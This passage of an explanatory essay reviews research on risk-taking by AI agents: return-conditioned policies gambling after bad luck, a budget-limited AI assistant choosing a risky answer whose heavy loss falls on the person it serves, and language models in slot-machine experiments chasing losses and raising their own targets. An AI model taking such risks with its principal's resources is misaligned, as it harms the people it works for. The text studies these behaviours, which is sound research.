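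### Good and bad luck on the way to a target

The coin example also shows how an ordinary return-conditioned policy behaves as its return-to-go changes. Suppose the policy has learned perfectly from data in which every available option appears equally often. After heads, it can keep 100 points, hand over half, take D (an even chance of 100 or nothing) or take F (a 1% chance of 5,000). After tails, it has the same three options as before. The results below are constructed and assume the operator asks for an exact total.

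| Total requested | Coin | Return-to-go | What the policy does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | heads | 0 | keeps 100 two thirds of the time, takes D otherwise | 83 |
| 100 | tails | 60 | always takes B | 30 |
| 50 | heads | −50 | always hands over half | 50 |
| 50 | tails | 10 | has no example to copy | unclear |

When the operator asks for 100, the policy becomes strictly risk-seeking after bad luck. It gives up a sure 40 for B, which has an expected value of only 30, because only B can produce a total of exactly 100. A re-checking threshold agent with t = 50 would take C, but the return-conditioned policy never does, because 6,000 does not match the requested total.

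If the operator asks for 50 points and the policy reaches 100 by luck, it is certain to waste the extra 50, because it copies attempts that had 100 points and went on to lose 50. A threshold agent might also lose those points, but it wouldn't aim to.

Longer tasks can lead to the same gambling without a coin. Suppose a system must collect 10 points in ten steps and has a safe action that earns 1 point per step. If a breakdown takes up the first five steps, the system still needs 10 points, but safe actions can earn only 5 in the steps that remain. The only recorded attempts that match the request are then ones in which a gamble succeeded.

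Operators often request a high return because they want good performance. Paster and colleagues point out that selecting attempts with high returns ignores the times when the same gambles failed. It can therefore favour actions whose best results are very good, even if their average is not. High requests also make the bad-luck case more common, since the system will seldom get ahead of its target.

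### When copying success is safe

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies a broader family of methods that train a system to imitate only successful attempts. Language model developers use the same idea when they generate many answers and train only on the good ones. Russo proves that imitating the successes exactly never lowers the success rate.

For a single decision, he gives a formula for the improvement. The success rate rises by a proportion equal to

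(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their average)².

In the gambling task, a return of 1 counts as success. The three actions succeed 0%, 50% and 100% of the time, so the average is 1/2 and the variance is 1/6. The formula gives a relative increase of (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3, which matches the rise in the success rate from 50% to 83%, but the policy still loses money on average.

The failure came from using "returned exactly 1" as a proxy for "has a high average return". Chance alone did not cause it, because the policy improved at the task it received.

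When the definition of success is right, the usual problem is that the policy hardly changes. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Copying successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain.

Russo also analyses the common practice of counting an attempt as successful if its return exceeds a threshold. He contrasts this with counting each attempt as successful with a probability proportional to its return, which keeps the average return as the objective. Both rules can be applied to the options after tails, starting from a policy that picks each option a third of the time.

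| Attempts counted as successful | Keeps 40 | Takes B | Takes C | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 33% | 33% | 33% | 43.3 |
| Those that end with at least 50 | 0% | 97% | 3% | 31.0 |
| Each with a probability proportional to its points | 31% | 23% | 46% | 46.9 |

The threshold makes the policy worse than choosing at random. If training is repeated, copying the latest policy's successes each round, the threshold version ends up always taking B, like an agent with a probability target. The proportional version takes C 98% of the time after ten rounds, like an expected-value maximiser. Neither becomes a threshold agent, because the threshold used to train one of them applies to outcomes, not expected values.

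A threshold can also help an agent find the best option. In Russo's example, 99 of 100 options average 0.5 and usually return something close to 0 or 1, while the other averages 0.9 and stays near it. A moderately high threshold picks out the good option better than the proportional rule does, but a very high one favours the volatile options. With the distributions he uses, the good option exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile one, but it exceeds 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6%.

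### Agents that stop when their resources run out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that have a budget to protect instead of a return to reach. These agents gain and lose resources as they act, and must stop for good when they have nothing left. They maximise their total expected reward and have no threshold. But an agent with a budget of b can't lose more than b, so it counts an outcome of R as max(−b, R).

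Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The user leaves when the total reaches zero. Suppose the assistant has 10 points and one round left.

| Response | Possible results | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
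| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the extremely detailed answer because it counts the loss of 100 as a loss of 10. With one round left, it would give that answer whenever it had fewer than 50 points. Limited liability gives the owners of a failing bank the same incentive.

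The assistant avoids the risky answer when enough rounds remain, because losing the user forfeits all its future rewards. In the paper's calculations, the switch happens when the task is somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds long. Rough arithmetic explains why. To build up a safer budget, the assistant could ask for more detail roughly ten times, giving up around 6 points each time, or 60 in all. The risky, detailed answer has a 5% chance of losing future rewards worth about 7 points a round. The expected loss is therefore about 35 points with 100 rounds left, which is less than 60, and about 70 points with 200 rounds left, which is more.

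Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that agents with large budgets choose the action with the highest expected reward. Agents with small budgets tend to be cautious over long tasks and risk-seeking near the end. This caution may be relevant to the distressed banks that reduced their risks in Ben-David and colleagues' study, since a bank that expects to survive has future profits to protect.

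The person the assistant works for, whom economists call the principal, may have to bear the whole loss of 100. In the last round, the principal would prefer the moderate answer, which is worth 7 on average, compared with 4.5 for the alternative. Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user would not help, because an assistant with 10 points would count even a penalty of 1,000 as 10.

The principal could instead reward a safe alternative. If a neutral user added more than 9 points, the assistant would ask for more detail, which never leaves the user very dissatisfied. However, the principal would then get a question worth 1 point instead of the moderate answer worth 7. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that changing the rewards in this way can rule out a bad outcome when some action shares no possible results with the risky one. They suggest that making the agent plan further ahead can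 also help, though this takes more computation.

All of this can happen without a threshold, but a threshold could make it worse. If the assistant had to expect at least 8.5 points and counted no losses beyond its budget, only the detailed answer would pass. If it counted losses in full, no answer would pass.

These results are theorems and numerical examples about agents that know all the probabilities and always act optimally. Jarne Ornia and colleagues think there is already reason to believe that reasoning models behave similarly, but the theorems do not show that.

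### Language models at a slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on gambling games. They use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that the models have cravings.

In the main experiment, each model started with $100 and could bet or stop after every round. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so on average it lost 10% of the stake. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own stake, from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the prompt, for example by telling the model to set a target, maximise its reward or note the odds. Each model played 3,200 games.

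| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average total staked with free bets | Average loss with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | $128 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% | $177 | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% | $483 | $52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% | $570 | $60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% | $182 | $17 |

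Bet size alone explains part of this difference. A player who bets $10 at a time can't lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and with fixed bets the models played between 1.8 and 9 rounds on average. When the models could choose their bet sizes, a single large bet could end the game. About two fifths of Gemini-2.5-Flash's bankruptcies happened on its first bet.

The models' reactions to losses are also hard to interpret. With free bets, the share of its money that a model staked rose by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win. The larger rise after a loss seems to fit gambling for resurrection, but the share can rise after a loss even if the bet does not. A model that bets $30 out of $100 and loses has $70 left. If it bets $30 again, the share it stakes rises from 30% to 43%.

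After a win, the balance is larger, so a given stake is a smaller share of it. If the same bet had won, the model would have had $160 and would have needed to stake more than $48 next time for its share to rise. The 28% therefore reflects real increases in bets, while the 58% combines the effects of larger bets and smaller balances. The measure also counts any fall in the share as zero, so neither figure is the average change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem with losses and treat their measure as one of exposure to risk, not of larger bets alone.

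### Separating bet size from the freedom to choose

To check whether bet size explained the bankruptcies, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum bet for both groups. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the group that could choose its bet size still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

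Some models avoided the fixed bets. With a stake of $70, GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of games and never bet again after a first loss. Gemini-2.5-Flash gives a better comparison because it played every game under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to stake $70 and in 62% when it could choose the amount. It chose smaller bets, averaging $48, but it played about twice as many rounds and staked $282 per game instead of $188.

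The models made many moderate bets. An agent trying to maximise its chance of reaching a target should instead stake as little in total as it can, much as the bold gambler in red and black does, because it loses an average of 10 cents on every dollar staked.

Another experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B separated three freedoms: naming a stake, changing it during the game and choosing from a wider range.

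| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model names one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses a stake of up to $70 every round | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model chooses a stake of up to $100 every round | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from letting the model choose again. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting is dangerous because it lets the bettor choose the stake after a loss, which is when people chase their losses.

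The option to make small bets could explain some of the effect. After losing a fixed $70 bet, a model has $30 left and must either stop or stake all of it. A model that can choose the size of its next bet may carry on with a few dollars. Small bets make it easy to keep playing a losing game, so the model could go bankrupt even if it is not betting to recover its losses.

This comparison comes close to testing repeated checks, but it varies only the model's freedom to change the stake. Under all four rules, the model could stop after any round, so it could always reconsider whether to play.

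### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of goals in a second game. Each round, the model could take its money and leave or choose one of three gambles. In the version the two open models played, one gamble had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the stake, another had a 25% chance of returning 3.6 times, and the third had a 10% chance of returning 9 times. All three lost 10% of the stake on average, so choosing a riskier one could not improve the expected result.

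Across the six models, prompts that asked the model to set its own goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. They also raised the share of choices going to the riskiest gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%. Telling the model to maximise its reward did not raise the bankruptcy rate in this game.

A goal can make riskier gambles attractive because the safest one may not pay enough to reach it. Suppose a model has $100, wants $200 and can stake up to $70. Winning the 50% gamble would leave it with at most $156. The 25% gamble could reach $200 with a stake of $39, and the 10% gamble with a stake of $12.50. We would expect an agent with a probability target to choose a gamble on these grounds, since an agent with a threshold on the average outcome would reject all three.

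Goal prompts raised bankruptcy by 16 to 33 percentage points in the four commercial models, but by only 4 points in LLaMA-3.1-8B and by a negligible amount in Gemma-2-9B. Many of the GPT models' replies reached their length limit before stating a decision, so the exact shares choosing the riskiest gamble are unreliable for those models.

The models raised their targets during play in 25–37% of games with a goal prompt and almost never in games without one, counting only targets they stated outright. Some of these increases came after the model had reached its earlier target. For example, after doubling its money to $200, GPT-4o-mini announced that it would aim for at least $500.

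These models raised their targets instead of settling for the old ones, so their behavior is not post-success indifference. Both can lead an agent to risk what it has won, but breaking ties in favor of keeping any holding above the threshold would not restrain an agent that keeps raising the threshold.

After losses, some replies read like attempts to win the money back. Claude-3.5-Haiku, down to $66, wrote that it wanted at least $100 and needed to gain $34 or more, which is return-to-go reasoning. In keyword searches, language about recovering losses became more common with free bets in five of the six models. But nobody has checked the keyword rules against human judgment, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

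### Misjudged odds

A threshold on expected value cannot explain why the models bet at all, because every bet in these games loses money on average. A threshold agent that bets must have misjudged the odds, followed a fallback rule of betting to reach the target, or broken a tie in favour of a losing bet.

Misjudgment seems to explain much of this behaviour. Lee and colleagues told some models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once would maximise their expected value. When models could choose their bets, up to $70, this information reduced bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma-2-9B. Bankruptcy fell less for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 82% to 47%, so that model kept gambling in many games despite being told that stopping was best.

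Stating the odds without drawing the conclusion had a weaker effect. Models whose prompts included both the payout and the chance of winning went bankrupt 5 to 8 percentage points less often than models with equally long lists of other hints.

The researchers also compared the two open models' internal activity in rounds with unusually high and unusually low bets. Adding the difference to that activity during play made both models bet more. Removing this component from the activity lowered the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma-2-9B and from 21.1% to 15.9% in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, adding it had a stronger effect after losses than after wins. The component therefore influences bet size, but these results don't show whether the models compare anything with a target.

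All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, and several were far more sensitive to the prompts than others. The results are a poor guide to how the strongest current agents would play the same games.

### A test of re-checking

None of these experiments tests re-checking a threshold in isolation. The return-conditioned policies match outcomes, the resource-limited agents maximise what they count, and the language models faced only losing bets and could change their goals.

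A direct test would give an agent a fixed minimum for its expected score and state all the odds. After bad news, the agent would face options like A, B and C, which distinguish a threshold agent from agents with a probability target or capped utility. A maximiser would also choose C, but it would never choose an option like D after good news.

The test would also need to vary when the agent decides. Some agents would commit to a complete plan before the coin toss, and others would choose after seeing the result. Both groups would have the same options and the same minimum. If only the second group rejected a safe 40 or accepted D in place of 100, re-checking would be the likely cause. A third group would show how often agents make these choices without a minimum.
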